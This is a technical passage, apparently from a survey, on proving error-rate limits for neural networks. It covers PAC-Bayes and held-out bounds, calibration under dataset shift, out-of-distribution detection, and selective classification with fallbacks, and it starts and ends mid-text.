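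In every case the limit covers the compressed network, which a manufacturer would have to deploy in place of the original. Recent low limits also rely, like the learned prior, on first training a network on part of the data. Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 data and then compressed only the changes that further training made. The compressed changes took up about 30 bytes, and the limit on the error rate was 20.2%. But after an extensive search for good settings, the further training barely improved the network, if at all. The 30 bytes therefore describe almost nothing, and computing the limit is again nearly the same as testing the first network on data it has not seen.

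### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The theorems above require a loss with a maximum, but this one has none because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. The usual solution is to mix a small share α of a uniform distribution into every prediction. The loss then cannot exceed ln(V/α), where V is the number of possible tokens. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.001, the maximum is 17.7. The theorems then bound the loss of the mixed predictions.

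Lotfi and colleagues computed the first bounds of this kind in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples and compressed the models heavily. Their second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), lists the weaknesses of this approach. A training set contains far fewer documents than tokens, so n is small and the penalty is large. Only drastic compression offsets the penalty, and the compressed models write poor text. The 2024 paper therefore counts tokens as data points, and it reports bounds better than guessing for compressed models of up to 70 billion parameters.

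Consecutive tokens depend on one another, so the i.i.d. theorems don't cover them. The proof has to use a theorem for sequences, which bounds the average loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each piece of text in the training set. The bound doesn't extend to text outside the training set, which includes most users' questions. The loss is also a poor measure of the harm that users care about, since a model can predict the next word well on average and still give false medical advice. Lotfi and colleagues themselves note that generalization bounds may miss properties such as bias.

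### Limits for unmodified networks, 2026

Most of the networks above are randomised or compressed. Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify the original network f with the help of a simpler surrogate h that is easy to bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong as well or the two give different answers. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(X) ≠ h(X) )

The last term involves no correct answers, so unlabelled images that f has not seen in training are enough to estimate it. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, the best limit was 17.4%, with δ = 1%. The choice of surrogate made a large difference:

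| Surrogate | Limit on the risk of the ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data, tested on the rest | 17.4% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28.1% |
| Compressed network | 35.1% |
| Network that a few chosen training examples fully determine | 57.1% |

The bound for the winning surrogate relies on a held-out test. Bazinet and colleagues note this and expected that surrogate to win because its bound has no complexity penalty. They also tried a bound by Than and Phan that needs no surrogate, which gave 90.6%, about the error rate of guessing at random among ten classes.

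Adding the two terms makes the limit loose. Even if f never made an error, it would differ from the surrogate h exactly where h is wrong, and the limit would be at least twice the risk of h. A low limit for f therefore requires a very accurate surrogate.

Göring and colleagues build the surrogate from the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for each image. To classify an image, the surrogate finds the training images with the most similar lists and takes a majority vote. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into five parts and train a separate network without each part. The limit on the final network's error is the sum of three rates, each with an allowance for sampling error: how often the vote is wrong on the part left out, how often it differs from the network trained without that part, and how often that network differs from the final one. For ResNet-50,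 a larger relative of ResNet-18, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the limit was 12.4%. They count this among the tightest limits on CIFAR-10 for a network trained from scratch and left unmodified. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the limit was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

The paper by Göring and colleagues also suggests why bounds on randomised networks are hard to tighten. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18. Its accuracy fell to 67%, while a vote based on the noisy representation still reached 84%. The last layer is fragile, so the noise in a randomised network has to be small enough for that layer.

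All these image results count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The table below compares them with held-out testing. Its last column gives the exact binomial limit with δ = 5%, treating each test error as a count out of 10,000 images.

| Work | Network that the limit covers | Images | Limit from the bound | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | randomised, 471,000 parameters | MNIST, two classes | 16.1% | 3.7% |
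| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | randomised, learned prior | MNIST | 1.55% | 1.2% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | randomised, learned prior, 15 layers | CIFAR-10 | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, unmodified | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, unmodified | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.6% |

### The objection of Nagarajan and Kolter

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the classical approach has a deeper problem than producing large bounds. Shrinking the class of networks that a bound must cover can tighten it, and the smallest sensible class contains only the networks that gradient descent actually produces. They constructed cases in which the bound is vacuous even for this class, although every classifier in it has a tiny risk.

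A simplified version of their linear example shows how. The correct answer y is +1 or −1. Each input has two parts, a signal and noise. The signal is y times a small number a. The noise is a random vector z with a large number D of components and a squared length of about 2na², where n is the number of training examples. Training multiplies each training input by its correct answer and adds up the results. The classifier compares a new input with this sum.

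1. On a new input, the signal contributes na² towards the right answer. The noise in the new input is unrelated to the noise in the sum, so its contribution is random, with a standard deviation of 2na²√(n/D). If D is 100n, this is 0.2na². An error requires a deviation of five standard deviations, and the risk is below one in a million.
2. Now take the training set and reverse the sign of every noise vector. The signal still contributes na². But the sum contains the original noise of each example, which now contributes about −2na². The classifier gets essentially every reversed example wrong.
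3. Random noise is as likely to take one sign as the other, so the reversed set is as probable a training set as the original. For practically any training set, there is therefore an excellent classifier, the one trained on the reversed set, that fails on all of it.

Any bound on the gap between training error and risk that holds for all these classifiers must be nearly 100 percentage points or more. Such a bound is vacuous, even though every classifier in the class has a risk of at most one in a million.

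One reply is that the example concerns gaps between sample error and risk in either direction. The troublesome classifier has high error on the sample and low risk, whereas a certificate only has to rule out low error on the sample with high risk. The objection is still serious, because the usual proofs bound both directions together. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) responds by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate. It accepts that the trained classifier belongs to no class with a tight uniform bound, but the surrogate does. In the example, a surrogate that keeps the signal and drops the memorised noise would work. Bazinet and colleagues also use a surrogate in their certificates, but they measure its difference from the trained model on fresh data instead of deriving it.

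*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved a broader limit. When networks have more than enough parameters to fit the data, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be tight for every training method and every distribution. The same network with the same zero training error may have learned a rule or memorised noise, and such a bound has to be the same in both cases. A bound can still be tight on some distributions and loose on others. Choosing a PAC-Bayes prior is a guess about which distributions the bound should be tight on, and a manufacturer needs that guess to be right only for its own data. The result does not apply to held-out tests, since they use data beyond the training set.

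### What these bounds add to a held-out test

Bounds from training data add nothing to the certificate when the network is finished and fresh labelled examples are available. The held-out limit is lower in every row of the comparison, covers the network that the manufacturer deploys, and needs no access to the weights. Both methods assume i.i.d. data from the operating distribution with correct labels, so a bound from training data does not protect against a change of surroundings or a wrong specification.

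These bounds are more useful during development. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all Q at once, so a developer can optimise Q on the data and check the bound as often as necessary, whereas repeatedly checking a held-out test while optimising would invalidate it. Changing the prior requires only a small correction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate to choose their settings, without a separate validation set. They calculate that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only ln(42 million)/30,000, or 0.0006, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Where labels are scarce, as for a rare disease, a developer might also accept a higher ε from a bound that allows training on every example, though so far the tight results have come from methods that set some data aside.

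A bound from training data needs at least as many examples as a test to establish the very low risks that safety-critical systems require. In the best case, the training error is zero and Q equals P, so KL is also zero. The PAC-Bayes limit is then about ln(2√n/δ)/n. For 60,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, three times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ that the zero-failure rule gives for a clean test of the same size. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would take about 15 billion labelled examples, compared with 3 billion for the test.

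## Why an uncertainty estimate is not a bound: the 2019 dataset-shift benchmark

Proving a risk of 10⁻⁹ by counting errors takes billions of labelled examples. A network can compute an uncertainty estimate for every answer without any labels, but the estimate does not bound the probability of error. A confidence of 99.99% corresponds to an error probability of 10⁻⁴ only if confidence matches accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the common estimates on inputs that differ from the training data. Even for the method that held up best, confidence on distorted photographs typically differed from accuracy by more than three percentage points, which is over 300 times an error probability of 10⁻⁴.

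### How networks compute uncertainty estimates

Most classifiers come with a softmax confidence. The last layer computes a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its softmax probabilities. For logits of 6, 2 and 1, it is 97.6%. Training raises the probability of the right answer on the training examples. Once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the answers more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation for the overconfidence it reports in large networks.

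They measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts n test predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. A network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, so its confidence was off by 16.5 percentage points on average. LeNet, an older network with five layers, had an ECE of 4.9%.

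Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all logits by one number T, which the developer fits on held-out labelled examples. With T = 2, the confidence falls from 97.6% to 82.1%, and the answer stays the same. The method reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Other methods average many predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w. It starts from a prior, which the training data turn into a posterior, and its prediction for an input x is the average over that posterior:

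p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

where w₁ to w_M are random draws from the posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, often a separate normal distribution for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, and here it stays on in use, so that repeated runs on the same input give different predictions to average. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpret dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. A deep ensemble needs no prior at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five networks on the same data from different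 random starting weights and averaging their probabilities.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input, as when a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, and is the source of the Bayes error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and is the only kind that shrinks with more training data. If every network in the ensemble gives 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them give 99% to "cat" and the other half give 99% to "dog", the average is the same, but the disagreement points to epistemic uncertainty.

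A regressor can output two numbers, a prediction μ and a variance σ², and learn both by minimising

(ln σ²)/2 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance where the errors are large. An ensemble's variance is the average of its networks' variances plus the variance of their predictions. If two networks estimate a distance as 20 and 26 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the combined variance is 4 (aleatoric) + 9 (epistemic) = 13, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 metres. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that the learned variance can overfit. A network that reproduces its training answers almost exactly also learns a variance close to zero.

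Evidential networks are designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single run. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. With S = K + Σ eₖ, the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the epistemic uncertainty is K/S. With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and the uncertainty is 1. If one class then gets evidence of 27, its probability is 93% and the uncertainty is 0.1. If the same evidence is split evenly between two classes, each has a probability of 48%, but the uncertainty is still 0.1 because the total evidence is the same, even though it conflicts. The training loss, written out in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), includes a penalty that pulls the output towards zero evidence. But the evidence is computed from trained weights,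 and it can be high for an input unlike anything in the training set.

### The benchmark of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates that are calibrated on ordinary test data stay calibrated when the inputs change. They trained standard networks on clean images, then rotated and shifted the MNIST digits and distorted the photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities, which gave 80 altered versions of each photo test set. These changes left the correct labels the same, so they could still measure accuracy and calibration. They also ran tests on newsgroup posts, 37 million advertising records from the company Criteo, and bacterial DNA.

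The table gives the ECE across the altered versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
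| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | no result | no result |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, whatever the method. Temperature scaling did well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply on strongly distorted ones. Developers fit the temperature T on clean images, so it softens the predictions too little when the network makes more errors.

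Ensembles held up best overall. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median, but the ensemble was clearly better on the harder versions. The advantage doesn't come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

The methods ranked differently on other data. Variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet. On the advertising records, its median ECE was 25.4%, compared with 9.7% for the plain softmax confidence and 10.0% for the ensemble. Temperature scaling raised the plain network's median ECE there to 11.3%. A manufacturer therefore can't tell from the benchmark which estimate will stay calibrated on its own data.

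In the DNA test, the classifier received a mix of sequences from ten kinds of bacteria it had been trained on and 60 kinds it had not. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right. Someone who treated that confidence as a bound would have expected an error rate of at most 10% among these answers, but the actual rate was more than 35%.

### Results from 2026

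Newer methods improve on these figures, but the pattern persists. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, large pretrained models for tasks such as classifying satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only in part. The paper concludes that these methods cannot really repair calibration under shift after training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method that had a lower ECE than most rivals at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that was more accurate than its baseline on distorted CIFAR-10 images but had about the same ECE. These comparisons show which method does better on known distortions, but they don't bound the error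 on others.

For language models, the simplest estimate is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined 685,000 answers to scientific questions from up to 20 models. In models trained to follow instructions, token probabilities tended to cluster near 0 and 1, which made them unreliable. The only well-calibrated method they found was measuring how consistently a model reaches the same final answer. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency may not match accuracy outside the seven datasets they tested.

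Calibration can also weaken on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers to calibrate confidence, with a guarantee that the paper says no longer holds once the test data differ from the calibration data. When the language of the questions changed, the method still had an expected calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities on other mathematics problems. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), says that current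 benchmarks do not adequately measure either calibration or transfer to new data.

### What calibration implies about risk

Perfect calibration would determine the overall risk. If answers with confidence c are right with probability c, the risk is 1 minus the average confidence. With imperfect calibration, the risk differs from this value by at most the true calibration error:

| R − (1 − average confidence) | ≤ calibration error

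If the average confidence is 99.9% and someone has proved that the calibration error is at most 0.5%, the risk is at most 0.6%. Bounding the risk at 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) this way would require a calibration error below 0.01%, and the errors in the tables of Guo and colleagues and of Ovadia and colleagues are mostly between 0.3% and 30%. Proving that the calibration error is small also takes labelled examples from the operating distribution, and a tester who has those can bound the risk directly.

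Calibration is an average over all inputs with the same confidence, so it reveals little about any single input. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that receives equal numbers of cats and dogs and outputs 50% for every image, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration can also hide a group of inputs with a high error rate. The obstacle classifier with an overall risk of 1% and an error rate of 5.5% at night would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 99% confidence for every image, but at night it would be wrong more than five times as often as its confidence implies.

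The measured ECE can also be far too low. Suppose a bin contains two equally large groups of answers. One has 94% confidence and is always right, and the other has 96% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its measured error is zero, even though each group's confidence is off by six points. Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a recalibrated network's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but measurements with finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Their measure averages squared gaps, but the proofs also cover the ECE.

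Their remedy is to limit the recalibrated model to B different confidence values. The developer fits a smooth correction such as temperature scaling, sorts the corrected values into B equally full bins, and replaces each value with the average in its bin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared calibration error is then at most twice the smallest that any correction of the chosen type can achieve, plus ε², where ε here is a chosen accuracy. This guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to B log B + (log B)/ε². The older method, which outputs the share of right answers in each bin, needs about B/ε². On ImageNet with 100 bins, the new method had a fifth of the older method's calibration error.

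The theorem contains an unspecified constant and the unknown error of the best correction, so it does not give a number by itself. But a model with only B confidence values allows a direct test of each value. Suppose there are ten values, and a tester has 1,000 fresh labelled examples for each. Dividing δ = 5% among the ten and applying the zero-failure rule gives, for a value with no errors,

ln(10 / 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.53%

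The risk of answers with this confidence value is then at most 0.53%, even if the value is 99.99%. This is a real bound for a group of inputs, but like every bound that comes from counting errors, it needs i.i.d. labelled examples from the operating distribution.

### What the prior and the approximation contribute

A Bayesian neural network's probabilities depend on its prior. After 100 right answers in a row, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives a 1% probability that the next answer is wrong. If the prior also counts 998 earlier right answers, the probability is 0.09%. For a network with a few million weights, developers usually choose a prior for convenience, and it is hard to tell which error rates it favours. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write that the quality of Bayesian uncertainty depends on a correct prior and a close approximation of the posterior. They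 add that even exact averaging over the posterior is not guaranteed to work when the inputs change.

A poor prior can make the stated probability of error in a Bayesian prediction too low without any warning, whereas in a PAC-Bayes bound it only raises the limit.

### Inputs far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network becomes arbitrarily confident if its input moves far enough in almost any direction.

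1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in one region, because there are only finitely many.
3. There, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the two largest logits grows in proportion to α, unless the classes have identical vₖ, which normal training practically never produces.
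4. As the gap grows, the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

With two classes, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. About five times farther out, the gap is 20 and the input resembles nothing in the training set, yet the confidence implies an error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, close to the threshold for aircraft. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only doubles the distance at which this happens.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues note this, but they found that networks still gave high-confidence answers on noise images within the permitted range.

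Distance-aware methods make confidence fall as an input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from distances to the training examples, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples. For ordinary networks, they propose training on noise images with equal probabilities as the target. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, but they do not prove that it always will. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does give a proof for its method, which adds an extra class designed to outweigh all the others far from the data.

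Experiments with distance-aware methods have given mixed results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a final stage that uses a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples) roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. In the 2019 benchmark, a Gaussian process in the last layer did no better than the other last-layer methods. A guarantee about inputs far from the training data also does not establish how often the network errs near that data, where most operating inputs should lie.

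### Why no detector can recognise every unfamiliar input

A monitor could be trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs and refuse them. Its training data would contain only familiar inputs, but in use it would receive both kinds. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 paper) proves that no algorithm can learn to make this distinction for all distributions. If the same input can be of either kind, the best decision depends on how common that input is among the unfamiliar ones, and the training data contain no information about that.

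Even when the two kinds are completely separate, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 × 28 images with 256 shades of grey, so the result gives no guarantee for a realistic number of examples. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

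Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about particular cases. They confirm that separation alone is insufficient, however many examples the algorithm collects, because any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and a detector that is right for one pair is wrong for another. But if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, the detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. They also prove positive results for separated distributions with smooth densities, and suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have such properties.

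Someone still has to justify τ for unseen inputs. The rule also needs a training example close to almost every familiar input, which is infeasible for raw images with thousands of dimensions. Even a perfect detector would remove only the unfamiliar inputs, so the network's errors on familiar ones would remain.

### Scores that rank errors well

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) write in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that a deep network's prediction probability "can not guarantee failure prediction". It can still be very useful, because a monitor can work with any score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Halving every confidence ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, and 80 of them are among the 1,000 images with the lowest scores. Refusing to answer on those 1,000 images leaves 20 errors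 in 9,000 answers, which lowers the measured error rate from 1% to 0.22%. A proof that uses fresh labelled data can turn such a cut-off into a guaranteed error rate.

Better ranking and better calibration often go together. *ChainUQ* (2026) measured both for language models on unfamiliar question sets, and its method improved both for most combinations of model and dataset. Ranking tended to improve more on the datasets where the baseline ranked answers worst.

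But a good ranking on test data may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones is also impossible in general. If new kinds of input receive high scores, as the unknown bacteria did in 2019, the monitor accepts them.

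## Refusing uncertain inputs: an ImageNet classifier with a guaranteed error rate

A selective classifier answers when a score is above a cut-off and refuses when it is below. Its selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it accepts:

R = P( accepted and wrong ) / P( accepted )

The score can be an ordinary softmax confidence, even though that confidence guarantees nothing by itself. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gave a procedure that uses held-out labelled examples to choose the cut-off and prove a limit on the selective risk. The paper applied it to networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

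### The search for a cut-off

The developer starts with a trained network, a score, a target ε for the selective risk, a permitted chance δ of a false claim, and m held-out examples. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the score of every example and sort the examples by it.
2. Set the cut-off at the middle of the list. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the exact binomial limit on the error rate from these two counts, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
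4. If the limit is below ε, try a looser cut-off, halfway through the part of the list still in question. If not, try a stricter one in the same way.
5. After k rounds, return the last cut-off and its limit.

For a single cut-off fixed in advance, the accepted examples are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of accepted inputs, so the binomial limit holds for them. Dividing δ by k corrects for trying several cut-offs. The search halves the list each time, so 25,000 examples need 15 rounds.

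The proof assumes that every cut-off was fixed in advance, but from the second round on, the search chooses each cut-off based on the errors already counted. This doesn't matter if stricter cut-offs never have a higher risk. With a bad score, they can have a higher risk, so a cautious developer would list 100 cut-offs before looking at any labels and divide δ by 100.

### The ImageNet result

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and split the ImageNet validation images into two halves of about 25,000, one for the search and one to check the result. An answer counts as right in the top-5 task if the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, and in the top-1 task only if it is the highest-scoring class. VGG-16 is an older network than ResNet-50.

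| Network and task | Target ε | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-5 | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-5 | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet top-5 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet top-1 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv's main result is a top-5 error of at most 2%, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, at an acceptance rate of almost 60%. Their published counts do not quite support it. In the half used for the search, ResNet-50 accepted about 14,850 images and got about 269 of them (1.81%) wrong. For these counts, the binomial equation with δ/k = 0.001/15 gives a limit of about 2.3%, but they list 2.0%. A limit of 2.0% would correspond to a δ of about 5%, and only if the cut-off were fixed in advance.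 The method still works, but interpolating between their results suggests that a valid 2% limit at the stated confidence would have required a stricter cut-off, with an acceptance rate of about 55%.

The number of labelled images also determines the lowest error limit that can be guaranteed. Even if ResNet-50 had accepted all 25,000 images and made no errors, the limit would have been ln(15/0.001)/25,000, or about 0.04%, and no choice of score could lower it further without more labelled images.

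### Why a bad score costs answers

The limit is calculated from counted errors, so it is valid for any score the developer fixed before using the held-out labels. If the score were a random number, the classifier would misclassify accepted images as often as rejected ones. The search would then find no cut-off that meets a demanding target, and it would end with few accepted images and a limit far above ε. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention this outcome in a footnote.

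The procedure uses the confidence score only to rank the images, so a score that ranks them better lets the network answer more often at the same guaranteed error rate. On the top-1 task, softmax confidence ranked the images better than a score from Monte Carlo dropout. When 60% of the images were accepted, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout.

### The score as a fault detector

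In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) apply the vocabulary that car and aircraft engineers use for faults and monitors to neural networks, drawing on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is either present or absent, so in their view a continuous uncertainty value matters only as a means of detecting faults. The standard's term for the share of faults that a monitor detects is "diagnostic coverage". Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring this share more promising than asking whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic, because nobody has a correct value to compare it with.

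Suppose a network makes 200 errors on 10,000 test inputs, and a monitor with a fixed cut-off flags 1,000 inputs, including 180 of the errors:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Network right | 820 | 8,980 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The diagnostic coverage is 90%. The residual risk comes from the 20 missed errors, which are 0.2% of all inputs. The binomial limit with δ = 5% is about 0.29%. The missed errors are 0.22% of the accepted inputs, with a limit of about 0.32%.

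Aravantinos and Schlicht also ask developers to list the faults that matter before measuring anything. "Missed object" is too coarse, because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may require different levels of assurance. If 5 of the 20 missed errors were overlooked pedestrians, the limit for that fault alone would be about 0.11% of all inputs. A developer who wants limits for several faults at once has to divide δ among them.

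Engineers normally use run-time monitors to guard against random hardware faults. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same input always produces the same failure. Engineers are expected to find and fix them. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural network failures resemble random hardware faults, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the network's output unpredictably.

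### The risk of the fallback

Detecting a fault does not repair it. Something else has to handle the refused input, such as a person, a second network or an emergency stop, and it can fail too:

R_total = P( accepted and wrong ) + P( refused ) × P( fallback fails, given refusal )

In the example, suppose a person reviews the 1,000 flagged inputs and gets 5% of them wrong. That adds 50 failures to the 20 missed errors, so the total risk is 0.7%, with a limit of about 0.85%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fallback, so a better monitor would remove little of it. The 5% has to be measured on refused inputs, which are usually harder than average, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary images would probably understate it.

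*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* describes two systems with a fallback. In the first, a fast classifier shares its early layers with a slow ResNet-101 and passes an image to it when the fast classifier's confidence is below a cut-off. The cut-off is set so that, with probability 99.9%, the combined error rate exceeds the slow network's by at most 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the slow network had an error rate of 22.3% and the combination 23.3%, with 32% less computation. The guarantee limits only the increase over the slow network's error rate.

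The second system is a simulated indoor robot that brakes when a network predicts that it may soon be unable to stop safely. The probability of an unsafe run is at most

P( run is unsafe without the monitor ) × P( monitor misses the danger )

Without the monitor, only about 30% of runs were safe. To reduce unsafe runs to 10%, the monitor has to catch at least six out of seven unsafe runs, before allowing for sampling error. The robot met the safety target but reached its destination less often. The proof assumes that braking works whenever the robot is in a state from which it can stop, and it covers only the simulator.

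Refusing an input can have a downside even when the fallback works perfectly. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) proves three limits together: a maximum selective risk, a minimum acceptance rate, and a minimum utility. The utility is the value of accepted answers minus a fixed penalty c for each refusal. On the everyday photo collection COCO, the paper's method could certify acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. On the image collection ADE20K, the simpler Hoeffding method did better. The developer has to know c in advance, so they still need to measure how often the fallback fails.

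### A guaranteed range for each confidence level

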